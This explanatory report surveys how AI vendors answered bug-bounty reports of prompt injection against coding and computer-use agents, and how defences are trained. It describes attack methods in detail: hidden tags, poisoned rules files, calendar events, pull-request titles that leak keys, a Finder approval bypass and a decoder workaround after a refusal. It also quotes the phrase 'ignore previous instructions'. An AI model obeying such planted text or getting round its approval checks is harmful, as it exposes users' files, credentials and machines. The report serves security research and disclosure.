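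The same malicious command could therefore be a known issue or a reportable bug, depending on the programmer's settings. This makes some sense if "Off" is treated as a security boundary, because a user who chooses it has been told that commands won't run without approval. Google has also patched a flaw that bypassed Antigravity's strictest setting, "secure mode", as CyberScoop reported. But the promise of approval protects only users who change the default setting. For the rest, probably the majority, such a command is treated as a known issue.

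### Anthropic's rules of May 2026

Anthropic (2026) closed its public vulnerability disclosure programme on 7 May and sent researchers to a bug bounty instead. The old programme promised no payment. Its October 2025 and February 2026 versions excluded "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models", along with content issues in prompts and responses. Planting instructions on a web page to see whether Claude obeys looks a lot like adversarial testing, so a report of such a hijack was unlikely to be accepted.

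The new rules don't contain that phrase. Anthropic now describes the bounty as being for vulnerabilities in its "infrastructure and code". It excludes "model content and responses", with jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations as its examples, and asks people to email such reports to a separate address. The policy says nothing about prompt injection, so it supports two readings:

- A hijack is a model response. The page contained some text, the model reacted badly to it, and no code malfunctioned. The report is out of scope.
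- A hijack is a flaw in a product. Anthropic's software gave the model a command line and let a stranger's text reach it. All three of Anthropic's examples concern what the model writes, whereas here the harm comes from what the software then does. The report is in scope.

The examples support the second reading better, as does the removal of the phrase about adversarial testing. But Anthropic decides at its "sole discretion" whether a vulnerability exists, so a researcher who spends two weeks on a hijack can't tell from the policy whether it qualifies. Google's and OpenAI's rules make this clearer, even when a hijack doesn't qualify.

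Under one of the smaller rules that matter for agents, a researcher may receive $100 if their report leads Anthropic to update its documentation to describe a security risk. This is more than a vendor pays for a report it files under known issues, and it gives researchers some credit for improving the warnings that users see. But $100 is very little for discovering a risk that Anthropic then decides to disclose instead of removing.

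Anthropic treats reports about a beta or research preview as non-core, presumably a lower-paid category, but only for the first month after release. Under this rule, the label would have affected rewards for only the first of computer use's nearly 22 months in beta.

In May 2026, Anthropic was working on a broader fix for attacks that bypass Claude Code's request for permission to run a command. It still welcomed reports of these attacks, but warned that it would probably close them as duplicates if the fix covered them. Duplicates, like known issues, earn no bounty. The difference is that Anthropic called these attacks vulnerabilities and had committed to fixing them.

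Anthropic does not count it as a vulnerability when file edits made in Claude Code's auto-accept edits mode lead to code execution. In this mode, Claude Code can change any file in its working folder without asking, and other software on the machine may later execute one of those files. An attacker could therefore plant an instruction that gets code to run without Claude issuing a command. Under Anthropic's rules, this is "the responsibility of the user that enables auto-accept-edits mode".

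This argument is reasonable for a mode that someone deliberately switched on, at least if they understood what it allowed. It would be much weaker for auto mode, because many people who use it never switched it on. Anthropic began making it the default three months after writing these rules.

Anthropic has paid much more for attacks on its models when it was especially worried about the outcome. In 2025, Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that works across many questions, against the system that stops Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. These attacks are direct, but like prompt injection they exploit a model's learned behaviour. So the reason the main policy leaves out hijacks can't be that weaknesses in a model are unsuitable for a bounty.

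### One hijack under each set of rules

Suppose a researcher builds a web page with an instruction in type too small for a person to notice. When an agent with default settings visits the page, it downloads a program and runs it on the user's computer, and the program changes some of the user's files. The attack works in six out of ten attempts. To compare the rules, suppose the same attack works on a product from each vendor.

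| Rules | Likely award | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Uncertain | Model responses are excluded unless there is a verifiable security impact, which the researcher would have to argue |
| OpenAI, March 2026 | Up to $7,500 | A third party hijacks the agent, the action is harmful, and 60% is above the threshold |
| Google, March 2025 | Up to $13,337 | The victim can't see the injection, and it changes the victim's assets |
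| Google's AI programme, October 2025 | Up to $20,000 in a flagship product | An indirect injection changes the victim's data |
| Google's Antigravity list, November 2025 | $0 | Running commands from untrusted content is a known issue |
| Anthropic, October 2025 | $0 | The programme pays no rewards and excludes adversarial testing of models |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | $0 or $100, possibly more | It depends on whether Anthropic sees a model response, a reason to update its documentation or a flaw in its code |

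The amounts are maximums or estimates, and every vendor keeps some discretion over them. Actual awards have been modest. Anthropic paid $100 and GitHub paid $500 for reports of prompt injection in tools that work with the code-hosting site GitHub, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*.

Small changes to the example would alter several of the results. If the attack worked four times out of ten instead of six, OpenAI's rule for hijacks would no longer cover it, though the harm to each victim would be the same. If the Antigravity user had set automatic execution to "Off", Google would want a report. If the Claude Code user had switched on auto-accept edits and the page got Claude Code to edit a file that another program later ran, Anthropic would hold the user responsible.

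The researcher could also go to 0DIN, a bounty programme run by Mozilla. It offers $5,000 to $15,000 for attacks that execute commands or code through other companies' AI apps, including Antigravity, OpenAI's Atlas and Perplexity's Comet browser. Mozilla might therefore pay thousands of dollars for the Antigravity hijack, for which Google pays nothing. But Mozilla can't fix Antigravity, so the programmers who use it would still have to wait for Google to do so.

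## What did vendors do when researchers reported hijacked agents?

In the best-documented cases from October 2025 to August 2026, vendors mostly fixed an agent when a researcher had bypassed a control that the product was supposed to enforce. They were more likely to close the report when the agent had simply obeyed planted text. There were exceptions in both directions, and in three cases a vendor rejected a report but later took it up. CVEs were rare, and some users got no official notice that their version was open to attack.

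### Antigravity's first week

Google released Antigravity on 18 November 2025, and reports of hijacks arrived within a day. Adam Swanda, who writes the Deadbits blog, noticed that Google had instructed the agent to strictly follow any message inside certain tags and not mention it to the user. Google meant the tags for its own software, but the agent didn't strip them out of web pages, so a stranger could put tagged text on a page and the agent would treat it as an order from Google. According to Deadbits, the attack worked every time with the tags and less often without them. In the demonstration, the agent wrote a file for the attacker, although the user still had to accept the change.

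Google answered the next day that this was intended behaviour, and linked to a known issue about data theft. Swanda found that understandable if Google wanted to treat every attack of this type as one risk. Still, the tags were a specific defect that Google could have fixed by removing them from outside content, without having to make the model better at resisting injections in general.

Mindgard found a more serious attack, and its dealings with Google were stranger. *Forced Descent* (2025) describes a programming project containing a file of rules for the agent. Once a programmer opened the project and sent the agent any message, even "hi", the agent copied the attacker's settings into a folder that Antigravity reads whenever it starts. The attacker's command then ran at every launch, even after the programmer removed and reinstalled Antigravity. The attack also worked with automatic commands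 set to "Off" and access to files outside the project disabled.

Mindgard reported this on 19 November. Two days later Google closed the report as "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)" and pointed to its known issues page. But on that page Google invited reports when the setting was "Off", as it was in Mindgard's test. Mindgard objected, and Google reopened the report the same day.

On 25 November, Mindgard noticed that Google had broadened the data-theft entry to cover "multiple vectors". Mindgard published its findings that day, and Google then replied that it had passed the report to the product team, which would decide whether a fix was needed. Google initially thought the flaw wasn't severe enough for a reward, though a panel would look again. Mindgard's account doesn't include a final decision.

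Mindgard denies that its attack was a prompt injection, because the agent obeyed the rules file as Antigravity is designed to do. It was still a hijack, because a third party had written the instructions. But Mindgard is right that better resistance to injections wouldn't have solved the problem, since Google had designed Antigravity to trust the file even if a stranger wrote it. Antigravity did ask users whether they trusted the project, but this was a weak safeguard because anyone who answered no couldn't use the AI features at all.

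Johann Rehberger reported five flaws in Google's Antigravity, including one that let planted text run an attacker's commands. Antigravity is based on Windsurf, an older programming tool whose code Google had licensed, and Rehberger had reported several of the same flaws to Windsurf in May 2025. He had reported another, the model's tendency to follow text that people can't see, when Google's chatbot was still called Bard. Google said it was working on fixes. Embrace The Red calls the necessary changes, such as asking a person before the agent uses a connected tool, "relatively simple".

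The known-issues page also seems to have discouraged at least one report. PromptArmor, the security company behind the data-theft attack that Willison publicised, never sent its findings to Google because Google had already acknowledged the risk. Yet the attack exposed two specific defects. One setting was meant to stop the agent from reading files containing passwords, but the agent got round it by printing the file from the command line. The browser agent's default list of allowed websites also included a service where anyone can set up an address and log whatever is sent to it, an entry Google could have removed in minutes.

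PromptArmor may also have read the page too broadly. In the text Mindgard quotes, the known issues did not cover Antigravity's browser agent, which sent out the stolen data, so a report about the agent might have counted as new.

### Two controls that vendors repaired

Google responded quite differently to a flaw in Antigravity's "secure mode", which runs commands in a sandbox and limits network access. Dan Lisichkin of Pillar Security found that the agent's file-search tool ran before those restrictions applied. The tool passed its input unchecked to another program, which could be made to run a script. An attacker only needed to plant text that got the agent to create a script and then run an odd-looking search.

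Pillar reported the flaw on 6 January 2026 (7 January according to The Hacker News), and Google patched it on 28 February and paid a bounty, according to CyberScoop's *Vuln in Google's Antigravity AI agent manager could escape sandbox*. Neither article mentions a CVE. Although the attack relied on prompt injection, Google repaired the search tool and, as far as either article shows, didn't try to make the model ignore injected text.

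The clearest fix on record involves a computer-use agent in the strict sense. Claude Code can operate a Mac's desktop, but the user must first approve each application for the session. Researchers at CodeAnt AI found that two of the approval checks made an exception for Finder, the Mac's file manager (Jha, *A Finder Authorization Bypass in Claude Code Computer Use on macOS*). The agent could click on Finder without approval. Once Finder was in front, the agent could keep typing and clicking there, and open a file that the Mac then ran as a program.

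CodeAnt's test isolated the fault well. The researchers approved one harmless application and no others. Claude Code blocked the agent from using a second ordinary application, so the approval list was working. But the sequence through Finder completed all 11 of its actions.

Anthropic confirmed the behaviour on 24 July 2026, the day it received the report, and rated it 7.7 out of 10 on CVSS, the standard severity scale. It paid a bounty on 17 August. On 25 August it released a fix and asked CodeAnt to repeat the test, and this time Claude Code refused the first click. By 28 August Anthropic had closed the report as resolved and was preparing a CVE and an advisory.

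Jha says this wasn't "push-button remote code execution". The user had to switch computer use on and approve some application, and something had to steer the agent towards Finder. Planted text could do that, but CodeAnt published a test of the approval list, not of planted text. Anthropic didn't need to know how often a hijack would succeed to decide that the agent shouldn't be able to use an application the user hadn't approved.

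### Three reports that Anthropic turned away

Anthropic has closed reports for different reasons, and has said that one of the closures was a mistake. In October 2025, Rehberger found a way to steal data through Claude's code interpreter, a sandbox in which Claude runs programs for a user. By default the sandbox could connect only to a short list of addresses, which were mostly services for downloading software but included Anthropic's own. Text planted in a document could therefore get Claude to save private data, such as an earlier conversation, and upload it to the attacker's Anthropic account, up to 30 megabytes at a time.

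According to Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*, Rehberger reported the attack on 25 October, and Anthropic closed the report within an hour as out of scope, describing it as a model safety issue. On 30 October Anthropic told him that reports of this type are in scope and that a process error had caused the closure.

Anthropic had already warned users that Claude could leak data in this way, and had advised them to watch it and stop it if it did anything unexpected. Rehberger pointed out that users might still assume the default list of addresses was safe. As a narrow fix, he proposed allowing the sandbox to connect to Anthropic only under the logged-in user's account.

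The technique still worked elsewhere after the report was brought into scope. On 14 January, Willison (2026) reported in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* that PromptArmor had used it against Claude Cowork, another Anthropic agent. Cowork's list of permitted sites also included Anthropic's address, more than eleven weeks after Rehberger's report.

In a case from February 2026, Anthropic stood by its refusal to fix the reported problem. Claude Desktop Extensions are add-ons that connect the Claude app to other services and to the user's own computer. LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* describes a test in which the user had one extension that read Google Calendar and another that ran commands. The user asked Claude to check the latest events and "take care of it". One event contained plain instructions to fetch code from the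 internet and run it, and Claude did so.

LayerX, which sells browser security, gave its own finding the maximum severity score of 10 and called the attack "zero-click", although the user had to ask Claude to deal with the calendar. Anthropic answered that the flaw "falls outside our current threat model", the set of attacks it designs the product to withstand. In Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*, a spokesperson added that the victim must have installed the extensions on purpose and allowed them to run without permission prompts. Anthropic recommended the same caution as with any third-party software.

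Both descriptions can be true. LayerX saw no confirmation request, and Anthropic says the user had switched those requests off. Nobody has published how many of the 10,000 users had done so, which matters more than the severity score. The comparison with third-party software is weaker than it looks, because people install these extensions through Anthropic's own marketplace, and each extension may work exactly as described. The danger came from Claude passing a stranger's text from one extension to the other, a combination that a user who approved both might never have considered.

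The third refusal concerned Rehberger's August 2026 attack on Claude Code's auto mode. The attack succeeded in up to 80% of attempts, but Anthropic said auto mode was working as designed. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* describes the method. A web page led Claude to download an archive containing a suspicious program and some encoded records. Claude refused to run the program and wrote its own decoder, which loaded a file that Rehberger had planted under the name of a standard component. He tested three versions five times each, and called the results representative of a motivated attack but not comprehensive.

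In Rehberger's paraphrase, the rest of Anthropic's answer was that auto mode is a convenience backed by a "best-effort classifier" and doesn't guarantee security. He largely agrees, and argues that the real protection has to come from the operating system, by sandboxing the agent and restricting its network access. But Anthropic had advised that auto mode needed no isolation, and a user who followed that advice would have had only the classifier for protection.

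### One technique against three GitHub agents

The security engineer Aonan Guan used much the same technique on agents from three vendors, which came close to a controlled comparison. All three agents worked on GitHub, where programmers propose changes through "pull requests" and discuss problems in "issues". Anyone can usually write either for a public project. The agents read them automatically or on request, on machines that also held the project's access keys, which work like passwords for software.

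*Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (Guan, 2026) first describes an attack on Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, which checks proposed changes for security flaws. Guan put instructions in the title of a pull request. The agent followed them and posted the project's keys in its review, where the attacker could read them. Guan and researchers from Johns Hopkins University then got similar results from Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent.

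Anthropic received the first report in October 2025 and asked whether the attack could reach more sensitive data. When Guan showed that it could, Anthropic raised the severity rating from 9.3 to 9.4 and paid him $100. It blocked only the command Guan had used to list the keys, and he says a different command would do the same job. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that Guan did not attempt a full bypass after the fix, so he has not demonstrated this.

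Anthropic also changed its documentation to warn that the tool "is not hardened against prompt injection attacks" and should review only trusted pull requests, as reported in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (Lyons, 2026). This advice is useful, but it removes much of the tool's purpose, because a project has the most reason to want a security review when a change comes from somebody it doesn't know.

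Google accepted the report it received and paid $1,337. It added instructions for the model to resist such attacks but did not change the agent's tools, according to SecurityWeek.

GitHub had built the most protection. Its software kept secret values away from the commands the agent ran, scanned the agent's work for keys before publishing it, and blocked connections to most outside addresses. Guan got past all three. The attacker's text was in a part of the issue that GitHub hides from human readers, so a programmer could assign the issue to Copilot without seeing anything wrong.

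GitHub first closed this report as "a known issue" that posed no significant risk, and said it could not reproduce the attack. Guan responded with code from GitHub's product to show that GitHub had meant to keep those values from the agent. GitHub then reopened the report and paid $500 in March 2026. It still called the problem a "previously identified architectural limitation", and said it was exploring ways to restrict the exposure further.

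None of the three vendors had published an advisory or assigned a CVE by mid-April 2026, when Guan made the attacks public, and none answered Lyons's questions.

By August the vendors were doing more in response. At the Black Hat security conference, the company Novee presented attacks that began with a single GitHub issue and worked against the vendors' own projects. Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, reports that Anthropic released several patches and assigned CVE-2026-54316. Google rated its flaw 10 out of 10 for severity and changed which content its agent trusts when it runs unattended, even though the change could break existing set-ups. OpenAI secured its own project and documented that an instruction file for its Codex agent could contain hostile text, but users with a similar set-up would have to read that documentation and make the change themselves.

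### The cases side by side

Dates are those of the report to the vendor where known, and otherwise of publication.

| Case | Date | What the attacker gained | First answer | Last known action | CVE or advisory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guan: Claude Code Security Review | Oct 2025 | A project's access keys | Asked for proof of greater harm | $100; blocked one command; changed documentation | None by April 2026 |
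| Rehberger: Claude's code interpreter | 25 Oct 2025 | The user's private data | Out of scope | Declared in scope; no fix reported | None reported |
| Rehberger: Antigravity | Nov 2025 | Commands on the user's computer; data | Known issues | Said fixes were in progress | None reported |
| Swanda: Antigravity | 19 Nov 2025 | Use of the agent's tools | Intended behaviour | None reported | None reported |
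| Mindgard: Antigravity | 19 Nov 2025 | Commands at every launch | Intended behaviour | Reopened; sent to product team | None reported |
| PromptArmor: Antigravity | Nov 2025 | Passwords and code | Not reported to Google | – | – |
| Pillar: Antigravity's secure mode | 6 Jan 2026 | Commands outside the sandbox | Not published | Patched; bounty paid | None reported |
| LayerX: Claude Desktop Extensions | Feb 2026 | Commands on the user's computer | Outside the threat model | Declined to fix | None reported |
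| Guan: GitHub Copilot Agent | By March 2026 | Access keys | Known issue; could not reproduce | Reopened; $500; looking at further limits | None by April 2026 |
| Guan: Gemini CLI Action | By April 2026 | An access key | Accepted | $1,337; added instructions to the model | None by April 2026 |
| CodeAnt: Claude Code on macOS | 24 July 2026 | Control of unapproved applications | Confirmed, rated high | Fixed; retested; bounty paid | In preparation on 28 Aug |
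| AI Now: Claude Code and Codex | Summer 2026 | Commands on the user's computer | No reply published | – | None reported |
| Novee: Claude Code | Aug 2026 | Commands and access keys | Not published | Several patches | CVE-2026-54316 |
| Novee: Gemini CLI | Aug 2026 | Access keys | Not published | Changed what the agent trusts | None reported |
| Novee: Codex | Aug 2026 | Lasting influence over the agent | Not published | Secured its own project; documented the risk | None reported |
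| Rehberger: Claude Code's auto mode | Aug 2026 | Commands on the user's computer | Working as designed | None reported | None reported |

### What users of old versions lose

A missing CVE matters most to people who choose which version of a program they run. Projects on GitHub often "pin" their automated tools by naming one version in a file and using it until somebody edits that file. Pinning protects them from unexpected changes, but it also keeps fixes out. Guan told Lyons that some users were certainly pinned to a vulnerable version and might never find out.

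A scanner would normally alert programmers to a vulnerable tool, but The Next Web notes that scanners have nothing to flag without a CVE, and security teams have nothing to track without an advisory. Anthropic updated its documentation, but a programmer who set up the tool a year ago has little reason to reread it.

By contrast, Anthropic did assign a CVE number to a flaw after Novee's work. Vulners' *CVE-2026-54316 Claude Code* lists the affected versions, from 0.2.54 until 2.1.163, so a company running version 2.1.150 can tell from that line that it needs to update.

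An advisory would also tell users to check for past attacks. Updating a tool doesn't cancel a stolen key, so the owner has to know that a theft was possible, check the records and issue new keys. Guan's attack left few obvious traces, because the attacker could then change the title to something like "fix typo" and delete the agent's comment.

Other users are less affected. Claude Code normally updates itself, so most Mac users should have received the Finder fix. Customers of a service that runs on the vendor's servers have no old versions to worry about, but they may still want to know whether anyone took their data before the fix.

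Microsoft has nevertheless assigned CVEs to prompt injections in such services. The best-known is EchoLeak, CVE-2025-32711, in which a planted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak a user's data. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in 2025. The Hacker News describes a later example, CVE-2026-21520 (severity 7.5), in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents. An attacker could put instructions in an online form and get the agent to send out sensitive data. Bar Kaduri, the researcher who found it, blamed the poor separation between the system's instructions and text from users, which is the weakness behind prompt injection in general.

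Flaws in coding agents have received CVEs too. OSV's *GHSA-x5gv-jw7f-j6xj* (2025) describes CVE-2025-55284 in Claude Code, where an overly broad list of "safe" commands let an attacker read a file and send it out without a confirmation prompt. Willison, in *The Summer of Johann*, lists CVE-2025-53773, also from August 2025, in which planted text got GitHub Copilot to change a settings file and then run the attacker's code. Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026), in *Caught in the Hook*, describe two more in Claude Code, CVE-2025-59536 and CVE-2026-21852, which let a malicious project run commands or steal an access key when a programmer opened it.

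So the vendors in Guan's case couldn't plausibly say that an agent flaw is too unusual for a CVE. They could say that no version of their agents is immune to prompt injection, so a warning about it would remain after every update. That is a fair point about the general weakness, but not about the command that Anthropic blocked. One version of the tool allowed that command and the next didn't, and CVEs record that kind of difference.

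### Do vendors fix broken controls and decline the rest?

Several cases fit this pattern. Google patched the hole in secure mode, and Anthropic fixed the Finder exception within about a month. Anthropic declined reports from LayerX and Rehberger, which showed agents obeying hostile text where the company had promised no firm barrier. The CVE from Novee's work also fits. The attack began with planted text, but the CVE is for a permission prompt that Claude Code skipped because Anthropic had approved a whole website in advance, including pages that an attacker could control.

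Other cases don't fit:

- Mindgard's attack ignored two of Antigravity's settings, and Google still closed the report at first as intended behaviour.
- Guan defeated three layers of protection at GitHub, which called the result a known limitation.
- The attack on Claude Code Security Review broke no control, because the tool had hardly any. Anthropic rated it critical, paid for it and blocked a command.
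- Google paid for the Gemini attack and tried to make the model more resistant, although the agent had only followed text in an issue.
- Microsoft gave CVE-2026-21520 to an injection whose main cause was the mixing of instructions and data.

The code interpreter is harder to classify, and Anthropic itself gave two different answers within five days. The list of permitted addresses was presumably meant to stop data from leaving, but it didn't, even though it worked as Anthropic had configured it.

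The fixes better fit a somewhat different rule, which is that vendors act when they can identify something outside the model to change. They blocked a command, checked a tool's input, removed an exception or rewrote the model's instructions. Such repairs are also much easier to test. CodeAnt could rerun the same 11 actions and see the first one fail, but a failed rerun would prove much less if the hijack worked only some of the time.

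This rule doesn't explain all of the refusals. Google could have stripped Swanda's tags from web pages, and Anthropic could have required a confirmation before Claude passed calendar text to a tool that runs commands. The companies' published reasons were about who was responsible for the risk or whether they already knew of it, not whether they could fix the problem.

A vendor's first reply to a report is a poor guide to its final position. Anthropic rejected one report in less than an hour and later said it should have accepted it. GitHub dismissed Guan's attack until he supplied evidence from its own code, and Google reopened Mindgard's report within hours of an objection. A less experienced researcher might have given up after the first reply, and all three cases would then have been recorded as refusals.

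### A skewed record

These 16 cases don't show how often vendors reject such reports. Researchers have more reason to publish when a vendor rejects their report. Swanda published because Google had ruled his report out of scope, and a researcher whose bug has been fixed may feel less urgency to write about it. Rehberger and Guan account for six of the cases, and both are unusually persistent. Several others come from companies that sell security products and benefit when a flaw sounds alarming.

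Vendors also fix problems that outsiders never hear about. In *Even Claude agrees* (2026), Anthropic says it found a hole in Claude Code's sandbox itself and released the fix on 31 March. Guan reported the same hole on 3 April, and Anthropic closed his report as a duplicate. He doesn't dispute the dates. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "anyone can view" the change in the public code, but few users read code changes to find out whether they were exposed. If Guan hadn't also found the hole, there might have been no news story about it.

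Some refusals are also missing because nobody reported the attack to the vendor. PromptArmor, for example, didn't report its attack. Nearly all the cases here involve large vendors with staff who answer such reports, whereas Piao and colleagues counted many companies with no reporting channel. AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes planting a disguised program in a code library and getting both Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to run it during a security review. The researchers concluded that the attack was outside both companies' disclosure policies, but they told the companies anyway and offered to help reproduce it. Other researchers who reach the same conclusion may not report what they find.

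## Is prompt injection a vulnerability, and can it be fixed?

Under the usual definition, prompt injection is a vulnerability whenever it lets an attacker do something the product should prevent. Some security researchers prefer to call it a way of delivering an attack, because the flaw a developer can fix is usually elsewhere. Nobody has found a way to remove the weakness from language models. Developers can stop particular attacks, make the rest rarer and limit what a hijacked agent can do. By September 2026, the best computer-use agents resisted nearly every attempt in their makers' tests, but in a test of coding agents without extra safeguards, a stronger attacker usually succeeded.

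### Delivery method or vulnerability?

Joseph Thacker, who finds bugs in AI products for bounties, argues in *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability* (November 2025) that injection is usually just the delivery method for an attack. He estimates that about 95% of the time, the real vulnerability is what the application lets the model do after a successful injection.

His example is an app that lets people chat with their email. An attacker sends an email containing a note to the AI, and the user later asks for a summary of the inbox. Thacker describes three bugs that this can expose:

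- The AI puts an image in its summary, and the image's web address contains the private text. The user's browser loads the image automatically, which delivers the text to the attacker's server. The fix is to ask before loading outside images, or to load them only from a few trusted sites.
- The AI emails the summary to the attacker. The fix is to make the user approve outgoing messages.
- The AI opens a web address that contains the summary. The safest fix is to forbid web requests altogether, and a looser one is to allow only addresses that the user supplied.

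The attacker's email is almost the same each time, but fixing the image problem doesn't fix the other two. Thacker complains that bounty managers treat such reports as duplicates because they all mention "prompt injection". He says this has cost him money, so he has a stake in the argument, but he is right that the problems need different fixes. Google made a similar mistake with Swanda's report about Antigravity's tags.

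Thacker allows an exception for cases where there is no missing control to add. Suppose a company uses an AI to read its security logs and raise the alarm, and an attacker inserts a line into the logs that tells the AI to ignore the break-in. A person could check every alert, but then the company would have no reason to use the AI. In such cases, Thacker accepts that the injection is itself a vulnerability and that it is hard to fix.

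The opposing view is that a broken security property is a vulnerability, whatever the mechanism. A person who uses the email app expects that strangers can't read their mail. If strangers can, the product is vulnerable, and the engineers have to work out whether to change the model or the way the app loads images. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) calls prompt injection a class of vulnerability.

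The CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability includes weaknesses that let someone violate an implicit security policy. Automatic image loading and a model's tendency to follow instructions in an email are both such weaknesses, and the attack needs both to succeed. The definition therefore gives vendors no reason to exclude prompt injection, but it is also consistent with Thacker's advice to name the specific bug.

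Both kinds of flaw have received CVEs. Microsoft assigned one to Copilot Studio for an injection that its finder blamed on the mixing of instructions and data. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, describes two more CVEs in Semantic Kernel, Microsoft's framework for building agents. Injected text could run code because of how the framework connected the model's output to its tools, the kind of root cause Thacker has in mind.

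The definition requires a policy that someone can violate. A web page that gets a chatbot to write its summary in rhyme is also a prompt injection, but it's hard to say what security policy the rhyme breaks.

Thacker's approach works well for the email app because the app can do only a few dangerous things. A computer-use agent can do almost anything a person can do with a mouse and keyboard. A developer can require approval before every download, but a click on "Submit" may be harmless on one page and cost the user a thousand dollars on the next. The less supervision an agent has, the more it resembles the log reader, where only a human check would help. Anthropic's study of permission prompts showed that human checks are weak. For computer-use agents, Thacker's exception probably covers well over 5% of cases.

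### The argument that no complete fix exists

In December 2025, OpenAI and the NCSC both doubted that anyone would ever eliminate prompt injection. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Language models don't reliably separate instructions from data.
2. Attackers adapt to the defences they meet.
3. So nobody can guarantee that a model will resist every injection.
4. So developers and users have to manage the risk, since they can't remove it.

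The first premise has wide support. Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the software security organisation OWASP, made the same point at a June 2026 conference, as Poireault (2026) reports in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*.

For the second premise, David C gives the example of a filter that blocks the phrase "ignore previous instructions". An attacker can rephrase it in endless ways, and the filter catches only the wordings its developer thought of. OpenAI likewise expects attackers to keep adapting, and says an agent may encounter their text in places such as emails, attachments, calendar invitations, shared documents, forums and any web page.

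Anthropic was a little more hopeful in November 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4.5. Its *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* called prompt injection "far from a solved problem", but said the company was aiming for agents that can do valuable work without significant risk from injection.

David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection partly to warn how long the problem could last. Researchers first described SQL injection in the 1990s, and attacks peaked around 2010, by which time databases were a core part of many websites. Better defaults made the flaw rare only after about a decade of breaches. David C fears the same pattern with AI, except that there may be no equivalent of the parameterised query for prompt injection.

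The argument is convincing about models, but it applies much less to the rest of the product. If the operating system blocks downloaded programs from running, it blocks them even when an attacker has fooled the model. So step 3 rules out a guarantee that the model will behave, but not a guarantee that a particular kind of harm won't happen. The first premise is also about current models, and a future design might keep instructions and data apart.

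David C accepts all this and recommends safeguards that don't depend on the model. He also draws a conclusion that is missing from OpenAI's post, which is that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model. (Whether a vendor may ship such a system with a warning is a separate question.)

### What people mean by "fix"

Much of the disagreement between vendors and researchers comes from using "fix" in different senses.

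Fixing prompt injection sometimes means stopping one attack. An early version of GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, found a technique called Fake Chain-of-Thought. It worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Hacker News (2026). That was a direct injection, but vendors treat indirect ones in much the same way. Such a fix is useful and easy to measure, but it may not stop the next attack.

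A fix can also mean removing the whole class of attack, as parameterised queries do for SQL injection wherever developers use them. OpenAI considers this kind of fix unlikely.

Finally, fixing prompt injection can mean limiting what a hijacked agent can do. Thacker's remedies do this, as does an approval list that keeps an agent out of applications the user hasn't chosen. These limits reduce what an attacker gains by fooling the model, though the model may be as easy to fool as before.

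A vendor that closes a report because "prompt injection can't be fixed" is referring to the whole class of attacks, but the researcher who sent the report may only have wanted a confirmation prompt. They can both be right about the facts, but the vendor still hasn't addressed the specific problem in the report.

### Training against an automated attacker

OpenAI's main method, which it described for Atlas, is to have an automated attacker find injections and then train the agent on them. OpenAI trained the attacker by reinforcement learning, in which it learned from which of its attempts succeeded. OpenAI chose reinforcement learning partly because a serious attack can take an agent through dozens or even hundreds of steps, with no sign of success until the end. The attacker has access to the agent's private reasoning, which outsiders don't, so it should find weaknesses faster than they do.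 It found strategies that OpenAI's human testers had missed.

OpenAI prioritizes training against the attacks that the current agent fails to resist. These attacks also show where to improve monitoring and other safeguards. If outsiders start using a new technique, OpenAI can imitate it and run it through the same loop.

In 2026, OpenAI used GPT-Red to generate prompt injections for training GPT-5.6, and it used the same approach for GPT-6 Astra. It keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it releases so that customers don't get a tool built for attacking agents.

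This kind of training is harder than teaching a model to refuse a jailbreak, because the agent can't simply refuse. If an email contains a planted instruction, the agent has to ignore it and still use the rest of the email to do its job. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem with one common training method, in which the agent gets a reward of 1 if it completes the user's task without carrying out the attacker's, and 0 otherwise. An agent that notices the planted instruction but stops work gets the same 0 as one that follows it, so the reward gives little guidance on what to do differently.

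How much usefulness the models lost varied widely in the experiments. Before training, the small model Qwen3-4B completed 61.86% of ordinary tasks with no attack present. After training, it completed between 49.48% and 60.82%, depending on the method and the attacks used. Another small model, Llama-8B, dropped from 40.21% to as low as 15.46%.

### Does more training data help?

In November 2026, He and colleagues also found that a larger collection of attacks can produce a weaker defence. They ran two automated attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on the same 560 practice tasks and trained the models on every attack that worked. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith collected 7,132 successful attacks to RL-Hammer's 4,282. The researchers then tried three new attacks on 40 different tasks and recorded the worst result for each trained model.

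| Model and training method | Tasks hijacked after training on RL-Hammer's attacks | Tasks hijacked after training on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Llama-8B, imitation of good examples | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation of good examples | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 |

PISmith's larger collection produced the weaker defence in three of the four rows, but the difference was big only in the first. In the Llama rows, the two collections were nearly the same size (1,783 attacks and 1,671). The study also compares two trained models, so it doesn't show that training made either one easier to hijack. Zorz (2026) points out in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that the researchers picked these 40 tasks because simple attacks had already worked on them.

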